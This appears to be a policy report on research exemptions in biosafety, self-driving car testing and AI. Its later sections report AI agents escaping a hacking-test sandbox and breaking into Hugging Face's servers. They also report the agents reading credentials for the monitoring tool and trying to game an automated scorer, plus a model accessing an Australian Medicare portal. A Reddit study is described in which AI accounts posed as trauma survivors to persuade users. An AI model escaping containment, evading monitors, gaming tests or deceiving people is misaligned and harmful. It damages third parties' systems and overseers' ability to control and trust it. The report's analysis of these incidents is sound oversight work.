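Any organisation that wants to hold a select agent must register, regardless of who funds its work, and the FBI must check everyone who will have access to the agent. The organisation needs permission in advance to transfer a select agent or to run a "restricted experiment", such as making the agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. It must report a theft, loss or release immediately. After reporting a theft or loss, it must also submit a completed form within seven days, according to a copy of the regulation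 on CustomsMobile. A release that exposes a worker must be reported even if the worker stays healthy.

The Federal Select Agent Program oversaw 230 organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred 14 matters to the FBI. It also denied access to 18 people after FBI checks.

In the European Union, Directive 2009/41/EC covers all contained work with genetically modified microorganisms, in companies as well as universities. It sorts the work into four classes, from negligible risk (class 1) to high risk (class 4). A laboratory must notify the national authority before it first uses its premises for this work. It can then start further class 1 projects without notice if it keeps a record of each risk assessment. Class 2 work requires notice, plus a wait of up to 45 days if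 the premises are new to that class. Classes 3 and 4 require written consent, which can take up to 90 days. Laboratories must report accidents to the authority immediately.

Class 3 or 4 work therefore can never start just because the authority has not replied, whereas a first drug trial in the United States or a real-world AI test in the EU can. The directive does not cover natural pathogens, which come under separate rules to protect workers.

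### Private laboratories and the Reedley case

The American system has a large gap between the Guidelines and the select agent rules. A university that receives any NIH support for genetic engineering must apply the Guidelines to all such work, including work funded by companies. If it breaks them, it can lose the NIH money or have to get NIH's approval for every project. A company with no NIH funding can ignore the Guidelines unless a local law requires it to follow them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* confirms that no overarching federal law covers laboratory safety beyond select agents, and that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

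NIH proposed a replacement for the Guidelines in August 2026. It would cover natural pathogens as well as modified ones, but would still bind institutions through their funding. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH asked the public how to encourage other institutions to comply voluntarily. An AI rule tied to research grants would have the same problem, since private investors and customers pay for most frontier models.

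The best-known example of the gap is an unlicensed laboratory in a warehouse in Reedley, California. A city code officer found it in December 2022 after noticing a garden hose running through a wall. Prestige Biotech, the company that ran it, stored and sold medical test kits. The building contained nearly 1,000 laboratory mice, as well as refrigerators full of samples. When inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) visited in May 2023, they found labels for at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV, hepatitis and the malaria parasite. They saw no sign of select agents. A congressional committee later criticised the CDC for not testing the samples, and reported that one freezer had carried an "Ebola" label.

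The NIH Guidelines did not apply because the company had no NIH grant. If the CDC was right about the samples, the select agent rules did not apply either. For months, local officials had trouble finding a federal agency that would take charge.

However, Reedley is weaker evidence for a new law than it first appears. The laboratory's known business was test kits, and federal prosecutors charged its operator with selling misbranded ones and lying to officials. An operator who ignored those laws would probably have ignored a duty to register too. Nobody in the town is confirmed to have caught a disease from the laboratory. A registration law would have helped mainly after the discovery, by giving inspectors a clear right to enter, seize samples and test them. It would also have made failure to register an offence, so officials would not have needed to prove what was in the freezers.

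A more typical case is a legitimate company that works with moderately dangerous pathogens without outside review. Other places have closed this gap without banning private research. Canada licenses laboratories that handle human pathogens in Risk Group 2 or higher, whoever funds them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH Guidelines compulsory for private laboratories in 1977. The city later became one of the world's largest centres for biotechnology companies. Harvard and MIT no doubt attracted most of those companies, but the rules evidently did not keep them away.

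### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

American policy on the riskiest pathogen research has changed repeatedly since 2014. The debate over this research began in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature and prevent a pandemic, while opponents feared that an accident could start one.

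In the summer of 2014, dozens of CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax after a laboratory failed to kill a sample, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. That October, the White House paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

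The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review such projects before it funded them. By 2022 the panel had reviewed only three projects, largely because the funding agency decided which ones to send, and a stricter review would not have affected the projects it never received. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the standard for choosing projects as vague.

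A broader policy followed in May 2024. It combined the review of potential pandemic pathogens with older rules on research that others could misuse, and required institutions to identify both kinds of research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, suspend work that might qualify, and replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

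The White House missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH and wanted tight limits, told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason. The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In the meantime, about 40 projects had to stop, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report. Roughly half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

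The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making an agent more harmful;
2. weakening the immune response or a vaccine's effect against it;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
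4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

If a project only might produce one of these results, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The scientist first decides whether the project falls into either group and certifies the answer in writing. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" certificates each year. A scientist who unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report it can cost the scientist and the institution federal life-science funding for up to five years.

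This addresses a weakness of the 2017 system, in which nobody outside the funding agency checked which projects it held back. But the definitions are broad. A result counts as possible if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and harm to society can include the release of dangerous information. 虎嗅网 reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it was meant to frighten researchers away from all work on infectious disease. Given the penalty for a wrong answer, cautious scientists will probably avoid some harmless experiments.

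The policy also has two large exclusions. It does not stop privately funded research, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping it would require a new law. Institutions with federal life-science money must report such work once a year, but institutions without it are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy's procedures. Purely computational research may also continue, even if it designs a new pathogen, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a federally funded scientist proposes to build the design.

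Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body. The policy gives the deadline for detailed guidance as 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which means either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Suspended projects must wait for both the review body and the guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The ban has no end date, but the White House must review the policy at least every four years.

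### How often containment fails

Stuart Blacksell and colleagues published the widest recent count in 2024. They searched journals and news reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 laboratory-acquired infections involving 51 pathogens, eight of them fatal. Half of the infections came from one type of *Salmonella*, which has caused outbreaks among students in teaching laboratories. They also found 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped a laboratory. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a later review, three-quarters of the escapes involved Risk Group 3 agents, and staff errors in following procedures accounted for 69.3% of all the events.

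These figures are certainly too low. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that no existing list is complete, partly because the lists depend on laboratories to report their own cases. A comparison with Canada, where reporting is compulsory, suggests how much is missing. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, or about 1.5 a year. Blacksell's worldwide total averages 14 a year. Canada has far fewer than a tenth of the world's laboratories, so other countries must be missing or not publishing many cases. Most of the infected Canadians were well educated and experienced, which suggests that training alone would not have protected them.

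Counts of infected workers are also a poor guide to the worst accidents. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and bacteria in its exhaust gave brucellosis to more than 10,000 people nearby. That is over thirty times the number of laboratory infections Blacksell counted. The factory was producing vaccines, not doing research, but the bacteria would have spread the same way from a laboratory with a faulty exhaust.

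The select agent programme has better data because it requires laboratories to report releases. American laboratories filed 639 of these reports between 2004 and 2010. Eleven, or fewer than 2%, involved an infection, and none led to a death or to anyone else catching the disease, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*.

The Federal Select Agent Program adds that, since it began in 2003, no worker has died and no member of the public is reported to have fallen ill because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. This is a good record, but 22 years without a public outbreak is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one outbreak every seven years. That rate might be tolerable for a disease that stays local, but it would be far too high for a virus that could start a pandemic.

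The record also depends on what the programme counts. In 2009, Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain of the bacterium. The strain was exempt from the select agent rules because scientists thought it harmless to people. Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that overloaded his body with iron, which the weakened bacteria needed to grow. The exemption was reasonable on the evidence of the time, but regulators had based it on the strain's likely effect on a typical person. Even the full rules might not have saved him, since they concentrate on security and registration.

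SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the original epidemic had ended. In Beijing, staff had taken virus out of a high-containment laboratory without making sure it was dead. One infected researcher passed the disease to her mother, who died. Blacksell's count of eight deaths does not include the mother, because she did not work in the laboratory.

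### Birmingham and Pirbright

Official inquiries explain how two British laboratories lost control of a virus even though outsiders had inspected them. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox in August 1978. She died that September and is the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother also caught it but survived. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself while Parker was ill.

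An inquiry led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct. A court later cleared the university of a safety offence, and experts still disagree about the route, but the inquiry's findings about oversight do not depend on the route. A national advisory group had twice inspected the laboratory and let the work continue, although the facilities were poor and some staff lacked special training. The World Health Organization had also told Bedson that the laboratory fell short of its standards. Bedson was hurrying to finish before the laboratory's planned closure at the end of the year, and he had told the organisation that the amount of work was falling when it was rising.

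Both sets of inspectors knew about faults and allowed the research to continue. They also underestimated the risk because they relied on Bedson's account of how much work he was doing.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. The strain matched one in use at a site shared by the government-funded Institute for Animal Health and Merial, a private vaccine company. Investigators could not prove exactly how it escaped, but they thought waste water containing live virus had most likely leaked into the soil from old, damaged drains. Construction lorries then probably carried contaminated mud past the farms. The disease reached eight farms before officials stopped it.

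The site's operators had known for years that the drains needed work, but had not agreed on who should pay. The agriculture department, which licensed the work, was also one of the institute's main customers. After the outbreak, the government moved inspection to its general workplace-safety regulator. An audit of only the laboratory benches and paperwork could easily have passed the site, because the fault was underground and two organisations shared responsibility for it.

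The United States has a milder version of Pirbright's conflict of interest. The health and agriculture departments run select agent laboratories while enforcing the rules on other laboratories. In 2017, the GAO found that the select agent programme was not structurally independent of the laboratories it inspects. The departments reduce the problem by having agriculture inspectors lead visits to CDC laboratories, but they are still responsible for both the research and its regulation.

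### What local committees catch

Nobody has measured how many dangerous experiments local committees stop. A committee usually asks a scientist to change a plan before approving it, and the minutes rarely give more than a line to a danger avoided this way. Even the number of rejected proposals would be hard to interpret, since scientists may avoid proposing work they expect a committee to refuse.

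The available studies look at whether committees follow their own rules. In 2008, Margaret Race and Edward Hammond examined committee records from across the United States and concluded that many committees were not complying with the Guidelines. In an earlier survey by Hammond's campaign group, the Sunshine Project, some institutions could not produce minutes at all. Hammond was a critic of the system and was looking for failures, but an institution without minutes cannot easily show that its committee reviewed anything.

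His requests for records also uncovered an accident. In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to the bacteria. *Brucella* was a select agent, so the university had to report the infection at once, but it did not do so until April 2007, after Hammond had asked for its documents. The CDC then suspended the university's select agent research, and the university paid a $1 million penalty in 2008. An outsider using a public records law brought the case to light after the local committee and the university's managers had failed to do so, despite the federal duty to report it.

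This suggests that local review works best when the committee has little to lose by being honest. A committee can sensibly choose the containment level for a routine experiment, because mistakes are usually small and requiring an extra safety cabinet does a colleague little harm. It has more to lose by reporting a colleague's infection, which can stop the institution's research and cost it money.

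NIH's draft replacement partly follows this division. NIH (2026) would let a single committee member approve some low-risk work, freeing the full committee for harder cases. Institutions would no longer have to tell NIH about minor incidents at the two lower biosafety levels, such as a bite from a laboratory animal. But they would have to post every incident report on a public website, including those not sent to NIH, and use a standard form for reports and minutes. Outsiders could then look for patterns without spending months on records requests, although an institution willing to hide an infection could leave it off the website.

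## Have exemptions let experimental AI systems cause harm?

An experimental self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and in July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke into another company's computers. In both cases, the law asked very little of the company before or during the test. That alone doesn't prove that weak rules caused the harm, because drug companies have had terrible accidents in trials that regulators approved. An exemption is to blame only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

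1. Was the system research-stage, that is, not yet on offer to outsiders?
2. Did a research exemption, or a gap in the law, leave the test uncovered?
3. Would a plausible rule have prevented the harm or cut it short?

Answering the last question always involves some guesswork. The Arizona crash comes closest to a clear yes on all three questions, partly because a public body with legal powers investigated it.

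### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with a driving system that it was still developing. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, and discarded the record of her movement each time the label changed. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for another second, a delay Uber had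 built in to prevent false alarms from causing violent stops.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the experimental system was driving. That left the employee as the main safeguard, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down, distracted by her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber used to put two people in each test car, but in autumn 2017 it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

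Arizona had almost no rules for such tests. A 2015 executive order let companies test automated cars on public roads with or without anyone inside, as long as somebody could direct the car if necessary. Companies did not have to apply or describe their safety precautions. State bodies had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. The federal government had no standards for automated driving and only invited companies to send safety reports. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking, so Uber could legally turn it off.

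Uber's move to Arizona is a clear example of a company taking an experiment to a state with weaker rules. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber then sent the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them, and got a California permit only later.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight". The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported.

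A rule aimed at inattentive operators would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, but a permit requirement without much content might have changed nothing. California's permit required trained operators and earlier tests in controlled conditions, but not a second person in the car. Arizona could have adopted the same requirements and still allowed the same car on the same road. Pennsylvania's guidance, which came out four months after the crash and drew on it, would have helped more. It calls for a second operator, or enhanced training for a single one, whenever a company tests above 25 mph. A second operator would have had a good chance of noticing that the driver was looking at a phone.

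Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When the company resumed in December 2018, it drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and had a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. Uber reran the crash in a simulation with newer software, and the simulated car braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and missed the pedestrian.

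Arizona changed much less, and the NTSB complained in November 2019 that any other company could still test there exactly as Uber had. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars, including test cars. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### A calendar of the Hugging Face intrusion

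During a hacking test, OpenAI's models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A research model that the company never intended to release did most of this. Only a few employees used that model, all for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, describing what it knew at each stage and what it did next.

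| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents (copies of a model working by themselves) using the internet without permission | Work on the models continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After a system failure, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials |
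| 7 July | OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about | It resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised a new alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
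| 20 July | Investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing where it came from, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys for those systems, some internal data and four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. The agents misused an account at a third company and a program belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that they also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including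 credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

The number of agents involved is more worrying than the damage. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research had identified 1,200 agents exchanging some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Press reports usually said instead that the agents were looking for the answers.

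For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop the public versions of its models from doing dangerous hacking, the public versions' standing instructions, and the automatic review of the models' actions. An accurate hacking test required removing the filters, but the missing review is harder to defend. OpenAI concluded in its report that the guardrails it uses for public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company could presumably have kept a version of the review that alerted staff without blocking the agents, which would have left the test results intact.

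### The decisions to continue

The decision of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. In the on-call staff's defence, they saw agents hacking during a hacking test, which may have looked normal. But agents had gained administrator access to an internal service the day before, so a closer look might have revealed a serious compromise eight days sooner.

Responders acted quickly on 5 July, and over two days they removed the access that agents had exploited, rebuilt the service and warned the software's maker. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet by a different route. The responders had treated the incident as a security fault in one product, but the late-May team had seen a broader problem, with models repeatedly trying to get out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July incident did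 not understand how significant this was, and calls the whole episode a "warning shot".

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Stopping in June would also have been cheaper. By the end of July, the company had shut down the research model and the models derived from it. It later delayed its next major model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

Much of the problem began before the hacking test. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed. A law covering only tests of dangerous abilities would therefore have applied too late to catch the first signs.

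### Whether the law left OpenAI uncovered

No AI law required OpenAI to stop the tests, get anyone's approval to restart them, or report the escapes of May and June. The incident fell below the harm thresholds in California's SB 53, and the EU's duties, as The Next Web notes, begin only when a company places a model on the market. The EU's approach is close to a true research exemption, while SB 53 applied to research but required very little.

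General law still applied. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (4 August 2026), a group of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had run an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". Hacking laws are hard to apply here because they usually require intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

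On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Announcing the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported that the state also accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI replied that it had published its findings, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

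The court has not decided the case. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control alleged in the suit counted as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, although a court might count many more violations. The state also seeks an order barring the practices, which could matter more. A lawsuit like this can punish carelessness only after the damage is done, and it gives a company little guidance on when to stop a test.

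### Would a rule have stopped the intrusion?

A law could have required the company to halt a test whenever a model reached the internet or another system without permission, and to resume only after someone outside the team had checked the containment. The late-May observation and the 5 July discovery would both have triggered this rule. The 27 June alert probably would have too, if the company's internal systems counted as "another system".

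A halt in late May or June would very likely have prevented the events of 11 to 13 July, though it might not have prevented a similar attack later. OpenAI paused on 5 July, fixed what it had found and restarted, and the models then found another way out. An outside reviewer could have made the same mistake, since nobody knew about the remaining flaws. But a reviewer would probably have asked whether agents had done this before, and the people in charge would then have learned of the late-May observation. The condition for restarting therefore matters more than the halt.

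Stopping for every alert would also leave OpenAI little time for research, because its agents probably do odd things every day. Limiting the rule to actual unauthorised access would mean fewer halts, but staff would still have to recognise such access, which they failed to do in June.

The rule would also depend on honest reporting inside the company. The late-May team had already noticed the problem and needed no new technology to report it. A mandatory halt would probably have prevented this intrusion, though this is more certain for the June decision than for the July one.

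### The Medicare portal and other break-ins

An OpenAI model entered the Medicare statistics portal, an Australian government website, on 18 June. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes it as a research model. The model was researching public healthcare costs, according to *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026), so this was not a hacking test. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened both public and non-public files.

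OpenAI and the Australian government agree there is no evidence the model reached patients' records, but their accounts otherwise differ. OpenAI mentions statistics and the names of internal files, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September.

The delay angered the Australian government as much as the intrusion did. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and testing records after the Hugging Face incident. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). That was 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI didn't know about it for roughly the first 58 days, so a reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by at most about 26 days, while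 better monitoring could have shortened it by far more. The government also lost some time. The agency that ran the portal read the email on 11 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found further signs of delay in official emails and texts.

The model in this case meets the test for a research-stage system. Rules limited to dangerous-capability tests would be too narrow, because this model had an ordinary research task. It is doubtful that a halt in late May would have prevented the incident. The model was looking up healthcare costs, so it may well have had permission to go online, in which case the failure lay in what it did there.

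Three other disclosures are thinner:

- **The German website:** Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local, which does not say whether the model was unreleased.
- **Anthropic:** after the Hugging Face intrusion, the company disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing before deployment, as Axios reported.
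- **Meta:** the company made a similar disclosure about its own models, also from testing before deployment.

The Anthropic and Meta cases clearly involved research-stage systems. They suggest that the problem is common across the industry and not specific to OpenAI's culture, although that interpretation obviously benefits OpenAI. So little detail is public that nobody outside these companies can say whether a particular rule would have prevented the break-ins.

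### The Reddit persuasion experiment

Academic research can also harm people, even with a committee's approval. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that AI had written them. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, a model guessed a user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts to tailor the arguments.

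The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI-written comments could be to people who did not know AI had written them. They argued that the question was important enough to justify the deception, and said they had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. They objected that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content and that nobody had consented.

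A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan and warned that the study would be exceptionally difficult. It advised the researchers to justify the study better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without asking the committee again. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the team agreed not to publish.

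This case fits the usual argument about exemptions less well. The underlying models were already on sale, and only the system the researchers built around them was experimental. No exemption in an AI law made the experiment possible, and the gap was instead in research ethics. Switzerland is outside the EU, the EU's duty to tell people they are talking to an AI had not yet taken effect, and Swiss law on human research mainly covers medicine.

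If the committee's advice to follow the platform's rules had been binding, the experiment could not have run in this form, and the harm would have been prevented. A university in the EU that repeated it today could argue that Article 2(6) of the AI Act, which exempts systems used only for science, frees it from the duty to disclose. Data protection law would still apply to the guesses about people's ethnicity and politics, and Reddit could still ban the accounts.

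### How far the evidence goes

The public learns about most of these incidents because a company chooses to disclose them. OpenAI found the Medicare case only because it reviewed old records after a different incident, so companies that have not done such a review may have similar cases. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. This is one side's account in a court case, and "lost control" could cover anything from a serious attack to an agent opening the wrong web page. Still, the public has detailed accounts of far fewer than 80 incidents.

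The outside investigation of the Hugging Face case was narrow too. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood's investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, an even shorter period than Mission Local gives. Both periods exclude the late-May observation and the days in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. The investigators also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards or response, so their report is good evidence about the models' behaviour but poor evidence about the company's decisions, which matter most for judging an exemption. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI for information about those decisions, and its report also omits the instructions that staff gave the agents. The NTSB had no such limits in Arizona. It interviewed Uber's staff, examined recordings and personnel policies, and publicly blamed both the company and the state in its conclusions.

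There is no public count of how many unreleased models are in use or how many tests companies run on them, so there is no way to calculate how often companies lose control of them. Eighty losses of control would be one in 125 tests if companies ran 10,000, but one in 125,000 if they ran ten million. The first rate would suggest that companies cannot contain their models, and the second that accidents are rare but a few could be very serious.

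The injuries alleged so far give more reason to worry about released AI products than about research. Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides and violent crimes. Florida's suit cites the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot, and the gunman accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. These are allegations, but nothing comparable is on record for an unreleased language model.

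That comparison also has limits. Hundreds of millions of people use released chatbots, so even a very low rate of harm produces many victims, while only company staff and test programs use the unreleased ones. Released chatbots mostly harm their users and the people around them, whereas Hugging Face and the Australian government had no part in the tests that affected them.

The record also contains almost no evidence on the harm that unregulated research prevented, for example by revealing which safeguards a product needed before release. It doesn't show how well stricter rules work in practice, either. Even for self-driving cars, where some states required permits and others had no requirements, the NTSB found in 2019 that no comprehensive study had compared the effects of these approaches on safety.

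## How does an exemption end?

A law can end an exemption on a set date, when a cap on numbers is reached, when the use changes, or when a regulator orders a stop. American rules on drugs, cars and AI testing include all four. These limits work best when someone outside the company can see the event that ends the exemption. When nobody can, or when too many people depend on the exemption, it tends to become permanent. US regulators, for example, left most laboratory-made medical tests alone for almost 50 years. When they tried to regulate the tests, a court ruled that they had no power to do so.

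### Dates and caps

Cars sold in the United States must normally meet federal safety standards, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can grant a manufacturer a temporary exemption. Under eCFR's *Part 555—Temporary Exemption From Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, most exemptions last up to two years and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months. A small manufacturer in financial hardship can get three years.

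The time limit is less strict than it appears. If a company files a proper renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides, so a late decision extends it. The limit also applies only to making the cars. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains that exempted vehicles remain subject to the terms of the grant for life, so they can stay on the road long after the exemption has ended.

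The cap limits how many people a mistake can hurt while evidence comes in, but it also creates pressure for a higher cap. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox won permission to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, subject to state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 a year, four times the cap. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* describes a draft House bill that would raise the cap to 90,000 vehicles a year. However, Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the vehicle bill the House committee had passed by June contained no major provisions on self-driving cars.

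A company can also claim that it doesn't need an exemption. Tesla certified up to 1,000 of its Cybercabs as compliant instead of applying for one, and is now under federal investigation (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

AI regulatory sandboxes mainly use dates to end exemptions. The table compares the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) and Senator Ted Cruz's federal bill, the *SANDBOX Act* (2025).

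| Scheme | First period | Renewal | Early end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Up to 36 months | For "good cause", with no stated limit | State bodies can recommend removal for undue risk or a breach of law |
| Utah | Up to 12 months | Up to two extensions of 12 months | At any time, for any reason |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | 2 years | Up to four renewals of 2 years | If the company breaks its agreement and does not correct this in time |

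Until May 2026, Utah allowed only one extension. The amendment that changed this also made user limits optional, whereas agreements previously had to include them. None of the three sets a fixed cap on users.

Exemptions under the SANDBOX Act would be the hardest of the three to end. The director of the White House science office "shall grant" each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement, so a waiver could last ten years. The EU limits real-world AI tests to six months with one extension. The director would also send Congress a yearly list of waived rules to repeal or amend, with a fast-track process for voting on them, so a temporary waiver could end with the repeal of the rule. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* calls this an unprecedented mechanism for deregulation.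 Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, emphasises that the bill would allow experiments in AI policy, but also places it in a broader movement to remove constraints on AI.

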